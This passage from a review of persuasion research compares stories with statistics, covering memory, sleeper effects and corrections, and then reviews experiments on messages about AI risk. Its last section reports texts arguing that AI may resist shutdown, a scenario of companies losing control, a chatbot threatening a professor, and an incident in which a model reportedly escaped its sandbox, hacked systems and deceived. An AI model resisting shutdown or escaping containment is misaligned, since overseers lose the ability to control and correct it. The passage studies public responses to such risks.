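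The drop is also uncertain. If donations varied about as much as in the first study, the 95% interval for the loss runs from roughly $0.20 to $1.70. The failed replication by Maier and colleagues adds to the doubt, because if a letter about one child raises no more than a letter of figures, there is no advantage for added figures to remove.

### Which should come first

Allen and colleagues left open whether the story should come before or after the statistic, and none of these experiments tested it. A leaflet that opens with Martin may attract readers who would skip a percentage, and they can then learn from the 8% how common such strokes are. Putting the 8% first may help readers see Martin as one case among many before they become absorbed in his story.

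Some indirect evidence supports putting the child's story before the statistics in donation appeals. People who did arithmetic before reading about Rokia gave about half as much as people who first answered questions about their feelings. But reading a figure takes much less calculation than solving five problems, so a number in the opening sentence may do little harm. An inexpensive experiment could settle this by presenting the same sentences in both orders, which would keep the length and information identical.

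### Whether the case is typical

A case can be typical of the group in the statistic without being similar to the reader's own situation. Hornikx varied similarity. People in Nijmegen, a city with an old centre and many students, read about either Tilburg, which the letter described in the same terms, or Wassenaar, which they considered much less similar. A case from a similar city is better evidence because the argument is that what worked there should, by analogy, work in Nijmegen.

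Readers recognised this when Hornikx asked them. Among those who gave an opinion on the council's choice of example, 73% approved of the similar city and 28% of the dissimilar one. Support was also higher with the similar city, at 66.7% compared with 57.9%, but that difference could be due to chance. In earlier Dutch experiments, similar cases were more persuasive in short fragments of text, but not when researchers put the fragments in a longer text. People may be able to judge how relevant a case is when asked, but not stop to do so as they read.

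The towns in Hornikx's letters were typical of the statistic, because the measure had worked in all 14. A story about someone who suffers a rare harm can't be typical in this way. If 8% of people with untreated high blood pressure have a stroke within ten years, Martin is an exception. A story about one of the 92% who don't have a stroke would be more typical, but it would be a poor warning about the risk.

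Readers may overlook the difference, as they did in the news experiments. A writer could reduce this risk by connecting the case directly to the number, for example by introducing Martin as one of the 8 in every 100 who had a stroke. But readers in the study by Hamill and colleagues ignored a plainer warning, so this may not be enough.

### What a writer can expect from using both

The statistic will probably account for most of the message's effect on beliefs and attitudes. Allen and colleagues' results suggest that a story adds about 0.06 standard deviations, though anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.2 is plausible. This justifies including a good story if there is room, but not cutting the statistic to make space for it. If readers need an accurate idea of the risk, a dramatic case could do more harm than good.

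Adding a story is more likely to help when the goal is to change intentions, but only if the story gives readers something the statistic lacks. The Dutch mothers saw a greater risk after reading the numbers but were no more inclined to vaccinate, and adding a frightening case may not change that. Hopfer found that her messages worked partly by making women more confident that they could get vaccinated, which is another reason to choose a character who takes action over one who only falls ill.

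The effect of adding statistics to a story plausibly ranges from no change in donations to a substantial loss. A charity with a successful appeal about one child therefore has little to gain from adding figures about millions of others. If it needs figures, for instance to show donors how it spends their money, it should first test both versions on randomly chosen halves of its mailing list and compare what they raise.

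## How long the effects of stories and statistics last

Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether the effects of stories or statistics last longer. Baesler and Burgoon, in *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*, found that statistics still influenced beliefs after two days, when stories no longer had a detectable effect. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, found that the average effect of a statistic faded by 73% within a day, compared with 32% for a story.

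### Whether statistics lasted better in 1994

Baesler and Burgoon's participants answered questions about their beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. At 48 hours, both the vivid and the plain statistic still had an effect compared with a control group. At one week, only the vivid statistic did. Neither version of the story had a reliable effect at either delay.

The effect of statistics was therefore detectable for longer. This doesn't show that it faded more slowly, because statistics were also more persuasive overall. Suppose that a statistic raises belief by 0.8 standard deviations and a story by 0.5, and that both effects halve in two days, to 0.40 and 0.25. An experiment that can detect only effects above 0.35 would then detect the statistic's effect but not the story's, although both faded at the same rate.

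Each participant also answered at only one of the three times, so a difference between Monday's average and Wednesday's could partly reflect different people. Each of the four conditions used a single message, so another topic might have given a different result at every delay, as results varied by topic in Baesler's later experiment.

The effect of the vivid statistic lasted longer than that of the plain one, but vividness did not make the effects of the stories last longer. The result for statistics resembles Reyes and colleagues' finding that vividness mattered only after two days.

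### Beliefs after one day

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) describe their main experiment in detail in a working paper with the same title. They recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 985 who completed both parts, a day apart. Participants considered three hypothetical products, one of them a restaurant, and guessed the chance that a randomly selected review of each was positive. They knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the best guess without further information was 50%.

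Each participant then read a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. One statistic was that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. Each story gave a single reviewer's verdict and described his experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, Justin gave a sushi restaurant a negative review because the fish looked stale and the waiter was rude.

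Participants guessed immediately after reading and again the next day, without seeing the information again. Graeber and colleagues used each person's first guess as the starting point because nobody can calculate exactly how much a rude waiter should change a guess. Participants learned nothing new about the products between guesses, so the researchers attribute any change to memory.

One participant in ten had a chance of winning $30, which depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen guess:

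chance of winning (%) = 100 − (guess − truth)² / 100

Here "truth" is 100 if a randomly selected review turns out to be positive and 0 if it doesn't. People do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. But it gave them little reason to work at remembering, far less than a patient choosing between two operations would have. If the right guess is 33%, someone who gives it wins about 78% of the time, and someone who has forgotten everything and guesses 50% wins 75% of the time. Since only one person in ten was eligible and only one of six guesses counted, remembering was worth a little over a cent.

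The table shows the results for stories whose details matched the reviewer's verdict.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect on the guess, in percentage points | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Effect one day later | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| Participants who recalled what kind of information it was and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

A statistic about many reviews had hardly more immediate effect than a story about one person's dinner. This can be reasonable, because the statistics often combined positive and negative reviews. If every share of positive reviews is equally likely at first, then after m positive reviews out of n, the best estimate of the share is (m + 1) / (n + 2). That gives 5/15, or 33%, for 4 positive reviews out of 13, and 1/3 for a single negative review. On average, participants changed their beliefs by about as much as such calculations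 justify.

A statistic keeps 27% of its effect after a day and a story keeps 68%, so a statistic has to start about 2.5 times as strong (0.68 / 0.27) to match the story the next day. In this experiment, it would have had to move the guess by 45 to 46 points, from 50% to about 95%. By the formula above, that takes something like 20 positive reviews out of 20. One-sided figures can have an effect that large, but most real statistics about hospitals, schools or restaurants would have a much smaller one.

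The multiple of 2.5 applies to these materials after one day. It also depends on extreme statistics fading at the same rate as mild ones. Graeber and colleagues did find that stories kept their advantage whether the first guess had moved a little or a lot.

### Why people lost the statistic

On the second day, participants wrote down whatever they remembered about each product. Of those who had read a story, 45% mentioned details from it. Only 7% of those who had read a statistic gave the correct figures, and hardly anyone mentioned their own earlier guess.

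The effect of a statistic seems to have faded because many people lost it completely, not because everyone remembered it a little less well. If people who recalled the information kept its full effect and everyone else went back to 50%, the statistic would have 5.6 points of its effect left (0.27 × 20.6) and the story 11.2 (0.61 × 18.3). The actual figures were 5.6 and 12.3. Graeber and colleagues found much the same in a more careful analysis, with virtually no gap between stories and statistics among people who recalled the information correctly.

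They explain the forgetting with a model in which people search their memory with a cue. Here the cue is the question about the restaurant. A memory is more likely to come to mind if it resembles the cue, and less likely if other memories resemble the cue too, which psychologists call interference. In a simplified form:

chance of recall = similarity of the right memory to the cue / total similarity of all memories to the cue

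Stale fish has an obvious connection with a restaurant, whereas "4 out of 13" could be about anything. Suppose the story has a similarity of 3 to the question, the statistic has a similarity of 1, and the competing memories add up to 2. The chance of recall is then 3/5, or 60%, for the story and 1/3, or 33%, for the statistic. (These similarities are invented.)

The working paper reports several experiments that tested parts of this account. In one, participants who read a statistic also had to imagine a typical review. This did not change their immediate guesses, but the statistic had more effect a day later. This is good evidence that qualitative detail helps people remember, because participants invented the details and so could not learn about the product from them. A web summary of the published article, also titled *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2024), attributes the gap to the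 qualitative content of the stories.

Other experiments varied the amount of interference. The gap between stories and statistics was wider when participants considered three products instead of one, and wider still with six. Stories lost more of their effect when they were similar to one another, and both stories and statistics lost more when the products were similar. A patient who hears about three similar drugs in one appointment may therefore mix up even the stories.

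Emotion probably isn't the main reason for the gap. When the details in a story were neither favourable nor unfavourable, 49% of participants still recalled its type and the reviewer's verdict, compared with 27% for statistics. Participants spent a median of 42 seconds on stories and 32 on statistics, but reading time had little connection with how much of the effect lasted.

The working paper and the published article differ on whether people recall a story better when its content is more similar to the prompt. The 2022 working paper found at most weak evidence for this and attributed its results to interference instead. The published article reports that similarity does improve recall. If that is right, people who remember a story well may still not think of it when they make a relevant decision. For example, someone might remember Martin's stroke whenever she makes toast but not when a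 pharmacist offers to check her blood pressure.

### Why the two experiments differ

The number of messages could account for much of the conflict between the two studies. Baesler and Burgoon's participants read one message, so they had no figures from other messages to confuse it with. Graeber and colleagues had participants read about three products in a few minutes, and their results show that this widens the gap between stories and statistics. Daily life is probably more like the second experiment, and may widen the gap further, because people come across dozens of numbers in a day.

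People can keep believing the conclusion of a persuasive message after they forget the evidence for it. Someone may read that 8% of people with untreated high blood pressure have a stroke within ten years, conclude that the condition is dangerous, and still believe so a week later without remembering the percentage. Graeber and colleagues gave participants no such conclusion. They asked for a probability about a made-up product, so people who had forgotten the figures had nothing to fall back on except 50%.

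The rate of fading in the product experiment can't hold for statistics in general. If a statistic kept losing 73% of its remaining effect every day, it would have 7% left after two days and about 0.01% after a week, which is too little for any experiment to detect. But Baesler and Burgoon's vivid statistic still had an effect after a week. Forgetting usually slows down with time, and conclusions that people accept and connect with other things they know probably fade more slowly than bare numbers.

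Another difference is that Graeber and colleagues compared how quickly effects faded, while Baesler and Burgoon measured the effects left at each delay against a control group. Both could be right about the same pair of messages. Suppose a statistic raises belief by 1.0 standard deviation and 40% of that effect remains later, while a story raises it by 0.4 and 70% remains. The statistic's effect fades faster but is still larger, at 0.40 against 0.28.

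In 1994, the effect of a vivid statistic lasted longer than that of a plain one. In the later work, a statistic's effect also lasted longer when people imagined a concrete example of it. The earlier sentence about fifty people on a bus, four of whom will have a stroke, makes the 8% concrete in this way. A writer who worries that readers will forget the 8% could try a sentence like that before replacing the figure with Martin's story.

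### Fiction and the sleeper effect

Some researchers think that a story can become more persuasive after people have finished it. An effect on attitudes or beliefs that grows after exposure is called a sleeper effect. The idea comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that an army film had changed some opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a message because they distrust its source, and later remember the message but forget why they discounted it.

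Researchers have had difficulty reproducing the sleeper effect. In 1974, the psychologists Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported seven failed attempts to produce it. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín did find the effect, but mainly when a strong message came first and the reason to doubt it came afterwards.

Fiction could produce a similar effect. Suppose a doctor in a novel says that high blood pressure is harmless before age 60. The reader knows that novelists invent things, but a month later she may remember the claim as something she once learned. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter tested this in 2007 with 81 people, some of whom read a fictional story containing false assertions about the real world. The assertions influenced readers' beliefs immediately, and had a larger effect in a group that answered two weeks later.

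This experiment was small, and the researchers inferred the growth by comparing two groups of readers, not by following the same people over time. They also didn't test a message with statistics, so the experiment can't show that the effects of stories last longer than those of statistics. And readers know from the start that a novel is fiction, whereas the classic sleeper effect appears mainly when the reason for doubt comes after the message.

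Oschatz and Marker tested more broadly whether the effects of stories grow by pooling 14 experiments. In each, people received either one narrative or one non-narrative message and answered questions immediately and again after a delay of one to 180 days, with an average of 62. The table shows the narratives' advantage in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Immediately | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
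| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 |
| All outcomes together | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Narratives had a larger effect on attitudes and intentions both immediately and after a delay, but the difference did not reliably grow or shrink. In the seven experiments that used fiction, it was 0.07 immediately and 0.08 later, which does not support a sleeper effect for fiction. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest growth. For beliefs, which Appel and Richter measured, the interval after a delay runs from −0.11 to 0.34.

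Oschatz and Marker conclude that the effects of narrative and non-narrative messages fade together. However, they find that the narrative's lead stays constant, and two effects that fade at the same rate should move closer together. If a narrative starts at 0.50 and a factual message at 0.36, the lead is 0.14, and it falls to 0.07 once both have lost half of their effect. For the lead to stay at 0.14, the factual message has to lose a larger share of its effect than the narrative does, unless neither fades at all. The constant lead is therefore slightly closer to Graeber and colleagues' result than to equal fading.

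Another of Oschatz and Marker's analyses suggests that the advantage of narratives doesn't last for months. The advantage was smaller in experiments with longer delays, with a coefficient of −0.002 (p = 0.037). They describe this as close to zero, but they recorded the delays in days, so the coefficient appears to be the change per day. Over 100 days that adds up to −0.2, more than the whole average advantage. The experiments also differed in topic and length, so this result is only a reason not to assume that the advantage is permanent.

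They also tested whether transportation, or absorption in a story, explains the advantage. Narratives absorbed people more, and more absorbed people changed slightly more. Multiplying the two estimates (0.21 × 0.05) gives about 0.01, a small part of the immediate advantage of 0.14. After a delay, they found no reliable contribution from transportation.

Twelve of the 14 experiments in the meta-analysis were about health. The non-narrative messages weren't necessarily statistical, so the meta-analysis can't settle the conflict between the two experiments that used statistics. It is more useful for choosing between a film about a patient and a factual film about her disease.

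### Stories that survive a correction

A story can also influence people after they learn that they should ignore it. In the experiments on invented companies described earlier, Musolff and colleagues told participants that the analyst's recommendation had a 50% chance of being about a different company. Participants gave an estimate, found out whether the recommendation was relevant, and then gave another estimate. When it was irrelevant, the correct estimate was 50% again.

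Participants who had seen only the recommendation ended up 1.3 percentage points from 50%, in the recommended direction. Those who had also read or heard a story ended up 4.2 points away. Musolff and colleagues repeated the experiment in several forms to check that people hadn't simply missed the correction. The figures are the remaining effects in percentage points.

| Version | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with a story |
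|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Correction on the same screen as the question | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Participants had to confirm that they had read the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Participants knew before seeing the recommendation that it was irrelevant | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Neutral stories | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The story shifted people's estimates even when they knew from the start that it was about another company, and so had no earlier mistake to undo.

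Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story makes people picture a company, and that the picture changes their starting estimate. Suppose a glowing description of the managers raises someone's starting estimate from 50% to 54% without her noticing, and the recommendation then raises it to 65%. When she learns that the recommendation was irrelevant, she subtracts the 11 points she added for it and goes back to 54%, because that now feels like where she began.

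Some of their evidence fits this account. After the correction, participants who had received a story rated their mental picture of the company as more vivid (3.7 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). The researchers asked participants to talk about the company for at least 20 seconds and analysed their tone of voice. Tone followed the direction of the irrelevant information about twice as strongly after a story as after a recommendation alone. Participants were also slightly more confident in their estimates after a story, although those estimates were further from the correct answer.

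The test with neutral stories examined whether any qualitative detail would have this effect. The neutral version of a positive recommendation still included the analyst's verdict, then said that the company had offices in several places and sold software for storing data. These details didn't suggest that the company was good or bad. The stories' extra effect fell to 0.87 points and no longer differed reliably from zero.

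Musolff and colleagues conclude that the persuasive content of the stories caused the lingering effect. That is plausible, though the experiment did not show that neutral stories have less effect than slanted ones. It detected no effect of neutral stories, but the 95% interval runs from −0.67 to 2.41, and the extra effect of the original stories in text was also 2.41. The two estimates differ by 1.54 points with a standard error of about 1.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.14).

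If the conclusion holds, slant matters more for whether an effect survives a correction than for whether it lasts until the next day, since people remembered even neutral stories much better than statistics. Musolff and colleagues asked for the second estimate within minutes, so their results don't show how much of the 4.2 points would remain the next day. What they call a "statistic" was also just one analyst's bare recommendation. A summary of 200 analysts' verdicts might have more effect after a correction, or less.

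Using invented companies makes the correct answer clear, but it also leaves people with nothing else to go on. Someone who hears a false story about a bank she has used for twenty years can rely on her own experience again once she learns the story was about another bank. But if a false story about a real company or politician confirms what she already suspected, she might resist the correction. Participants in these experiments had no such reason to resist it, so the remaining effect could be larger or smaller for topics that people already know and care about.

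## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Few experiments on messages about AI risk compare a story with a statistic. Most vary something else, such as the argument, the kind of risk or the tone. Many concern existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently leave humanity without power over its future. Stories and statistics are both hard to use for this risk because there are no past victims to describe or cases to count.

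### One victim or many

The closest test of stories against statistics is an experiment Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, which her team posted online in 2024. Ward and colleagues wrote short texts about several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each risk had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

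Concern rose after both kinds of text, but it rose 0.06 points more after the texts about an individual (p = 0.016, 95% interval about 0.01 to 0.11). If the scores had a standard deviation of about 1, which is common on a five-point scale, that difference is a d of about 0.06, roughly as small as the average identifiable victim effect in charity appeals.

The two versions, like Martin's story and the bare 8%, differed in vividness as well as in the type of evidence. Ward and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the two, and attributed 0.04 of the 0.06 to vividness. However, they did not vary vividness on its own, and readers may call a story vivid because it worried them. The remaining 0.02 did not differ reliably from zero, so the researchers concluded that vividness fully explained the effect. But its standard error was 0.03, so the part that vividness doesn't explain could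 be as large as the whole effect.

The team's write-up is also inconsistent about vividness. According to the text, readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, but according to a figure caption, they found them less vivid. The caption is probably wrong, because in the mediation analysis, stories about individuals raised concern through vividness. If readers had found those stories less vivid, that result would mean that less vivid stories worried people more.

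Readers found the story of a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent the most compelling. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. An invented victim can evidently hold readers' attention, but the experiment can't show that invented stories work as well as true ones, because a nerve agent is also a more frightening subject than a biased camera.

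### A takeover scenario against an argument

Writers on existential risk can describe how AI might take over or argue that it might, but they can't describe a past victim. Two small experiments compared descriptions of a takeover with arguments that one might happen.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts each. Eighty participants came from an online panel, and the other 20 were friends and family. Three of the texts were arguments. The first was that many experts are worried. The second was that AI systems pursue their goals too literally, and may resist being switched off because that would stop them from reaching a goal. The third compared people training a superintelligent AI to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The fourth text was a story in which companies gradually lose control of their AI systems.

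Participants then reported how the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Wilson scored the answers from −1 (less) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' worries | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1 min 37 s |
| Literal goals | 1.24 | 1.60 | 3 min 5 s |
| Eight-year-old employer | 1.36 | 1.60 | 3 min 11 s |
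| Story of lost control | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4 min 11 s |

The story had the highest averages, but the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant for either concern (p = 0.18) or regulation (p = 0.40). When Wilson's percentages are used to compare the story with the three arguments together, the story has an advantage of d = 0.5 for concern, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 0.9. Even this comparison favors the story, because testing whichever of four averages is highest produces a "significant" lead too often.

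The story text also contained arguments. It opened with real incidents, such as a Microsoft chatbot threatening a philosophy professor, and had no individual characters. Halfway through came a debate in which one side called for regulating all AI companies, which alone could explain why the story's readers became more supportive of regulation. The story text also took the longest to read. The eight-year-old employer is a small story in the middle of an argument. Wilson's experiment therefore compares four particular texts and isn't a clean test of stories against arguments.

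Wilson also reports that 79% of participants became more concerned, and takes this as confirmation that a few minutes' reading can change people's views. But the question made such a result likely, since three of the five answers meant more concern and only one meant less. The study also had no comparison group that read something unrelated, so we can't tell how much of the 79% was due to the texts.

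A survey of AI experts included a similar comparison. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, invited 1,090 people with experience in machine learning. Of these, 111 took part and 87 continued past the reading stage. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
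- an argument by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, about the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of several new technologies
- a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, which served as the control

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Their views changed little, and no text had a reliably larger effect than another. They rated Russell's text as the most plausible and convincing. Field suggests that material backed by experts was better received than alarmist scenarios.

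That suggestion needs stronger evidence. With about 22 experts per text, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, far larger than most messages produce. Russell's reputation among AI researchers may also have helped his text as much as its form did. One expert dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but others objected that the writer had extended a trend on a graph into the future. Experts can reject a scenario because of the forecast it depends on, even if they don't mind the story.

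Members of the public in Wilson's experiment seemed to favour the scenario, while Field's experts seemed to favour the argument. The two audiences may differ because experts are better able to judge an argument about their own subject. But either result could easily be due to chance, and the studies measured different outcomes. Wilson asked people how their concern had changed, while Field's experts rated whether the text was convincing.

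### What arguments do on their own

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans on arguments for existential risk. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. Their first estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% left it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a gap at least as large as the one between 20% and 15% would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Some of the movement was probably noise. People changed their answers more often in both directions when they used a slider, perhaps because they couldn't find the same number again.

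The arguments were less persuasive when a list of counterarguments followed each one. Of the 40 people who saw these lists, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. This suggests that a balanced presentation can reduce people's estimates of the risk, even when it begins with the case for worrying. But the sample was small, and AI Impacts compared separate polls rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not. The group describes the survey as casual.

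One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the three least effective at raising estimates of existential risk. Some of them probably meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, the rating was a poor guide to whether the argument changed anyone's estimate, as Collins and colleagues would have predicted from their work on the illusion of persuasion.

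The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often rely on, did worst at raising estimates. Readers apparently took it to mean that experts put the risk at around 5%, so someone who had just answered 11% could sensibly lower her estimate. Wilson's text about experts also mentioned a 5% chance of catastrophe, and most of its readers reported feeling more concerned. A figure of 5% can sound alarming and still be lower than what readers already believed, so whether the argument appears to work may depend on whether the researcher asks about concern or about a probability.

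Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found larger changes after a longer event, a public talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after the event.

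Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds more dramatic, but people chose from seven broad bands and the middle person moved up by just one. The increase was larger among people who had previously heard less about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
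|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers would plausibly change their minds more, since the others had probably heard most of the arguments already. But the attendees described their earlier familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just changed her mind might well have felt that she had known little before.

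The study also had no control group, and its audience was unusual. People who attend an event about a book with this title are likely to take the risk seriously, and their starting average was about twice the one in the AI Impacts polls. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the increase is exaggerated. The survey's anonymity reduced the pressure to please the speaker but didn't remove it. Because everyone attended the same event, the results can't show whether the arguments, the counterarguments or Soares himself caused the increase.

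### Which risks people respond to

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is causing now. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the headlines about catastrophic risk made people more afraid of a catastrophe but didn't make them less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about a catastrophe.

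These experiments compare topics. A headline about extinction usually makes a claim without giving a case or a figure, so the results show that the subject alone can increase fear of a catastrophe, at least briefly. They don't show which kind of evidence would increase it most.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues compared 18 short messages they had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In an online survey, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second last in most demographic groups.

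Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can't show this because it only ranks the messages. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition, one theme would still rank last. The researchers also asked participants to judge the messages rather than measuring changes in their beliefs or actions, and people's judgments of persuasiveness are unreliable. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. A headline about extinction may make people more afraid of extinction even if they find a message about their jobs more compelling.

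The paper offers three reasons for the low ranking of existential risk: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience they can connect to an AI takeover. All three are plausible, but the survey didn't test any of them.

A first-person message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. People chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as evidence against vivid storytelling that feels detached from everyday life. But the message was a single sentence, with no room for a scene or a plot, and people may have found the claim hard to believe.

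### Tone, wording and closeness in time

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student named Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe if people misuse it or it gets out of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

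The fearful article raised perceptions of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it as extremely low was a third of the control group's. The fearful article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in AI development.

All three articles increased support for regulating AI through a federal agency. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article expected regulation to work better than the other readers did, unsurprisingly, since their article described ways to reduce the risk. The articles therefore differed in content as well as tone. There was only one article for each tone, so other differences between them could also have mattered. The dissertation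 also reports tests of many outcomes without firm predictions.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, kept the content nearly constant. They gave 718 Americans articles on either large language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the versions used human-like language, such as the statement that nobody understands how the models "think". The others used plainer wording, such as the statement that nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models.

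The difference in wording had little or no effect on almost all of the 13 outcomes, which included fear of losing control of AI and views on whether it will replace doctors. Human-like wording differs from vivid wording, but both are matters of style. The null results are more informative than most in the vividness literature because the groups were much larger and the researchers used a method that can provide evidence against a meaningful effect.

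Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable than the one for safety testing, because people answered the same question before and after. The two surveys asked different questions about safety testing, and everyone received them in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the second set of questions. The researchers also tested only the change within this group and didn't compare it with the change among people who read the neutral articles.

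Closeness in time is part of the standard definition of vividness. In a study by Menon and Zhang, 2,440 American adults read about the rapid development of AI, with different timelines for the arrival of human-level AI. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but didn't noticeably change their support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

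Menon and Zhang therefore question the assumption that making a technological threat feel more immediate will increase support for government action. Similarly, the personalised stories about science funding made the problem feel closer but hardly changed attitudes. However, a nearer date is not a vivid way to make a threat feel close. According to UC Merced, participants read about the technology and the timeline, not about a particular person losing a job, so the result is little evidence of how persuasive such a story would be.

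### A real incident in place of executives' warnings

The most recent evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

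The script was an argument for safety regulations. In the first round, its evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe was a set of warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Both groups supported the proposed regulations, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

Between the rounds, more details emerged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants no longer dismissed future risks as fearmongering. Most hadn't heard of the incident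 before, and many were horrified.

The focus groups are useful for learning which objections people raise and which words they use, but they can't show that the account of the incident caused the improvement. Engagious didn't assign people at random to the two scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade, or other news may have changed their views. The researchers also rewrote other parts of the script. They dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, argued that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive.

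Focus groups are also small, and one confident speaker can influence the rest. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, so readers can't tell how large the "sizable persuasive effect" was. The dials record people's reactions while they listen to a script, but don't measure what they believe a week later.

The comparison is also between an account of an incident and the opinions of executives, whom people may distrust for other reasons, not between a story and a statistic. The account gave most listeners new information, too. A single real case is good evidence against the belief that AI systems never escape their developers' control, but much weaker evidence that they will cause a catastrophe.

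Trippenbach and colleagues describe a similar pattern in internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They take this as a sign that stories of present harm can make the public care about AI policy. But the cases also led to lawsuits, which may have prompted the searches instead.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the information in the Hugging Face account from the effect of how it is told. Some people would read a one-sentence report that an AI system had escaped and hacked other computers, some would read the full story, and others would read the executives' warnings or an unrelated text. If the one-sentence report worked as well as the story, listeners in the focus groups probably responded to the event itself rather than to how Engagious told it.

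## Choosing between stories and arguments about AI risk

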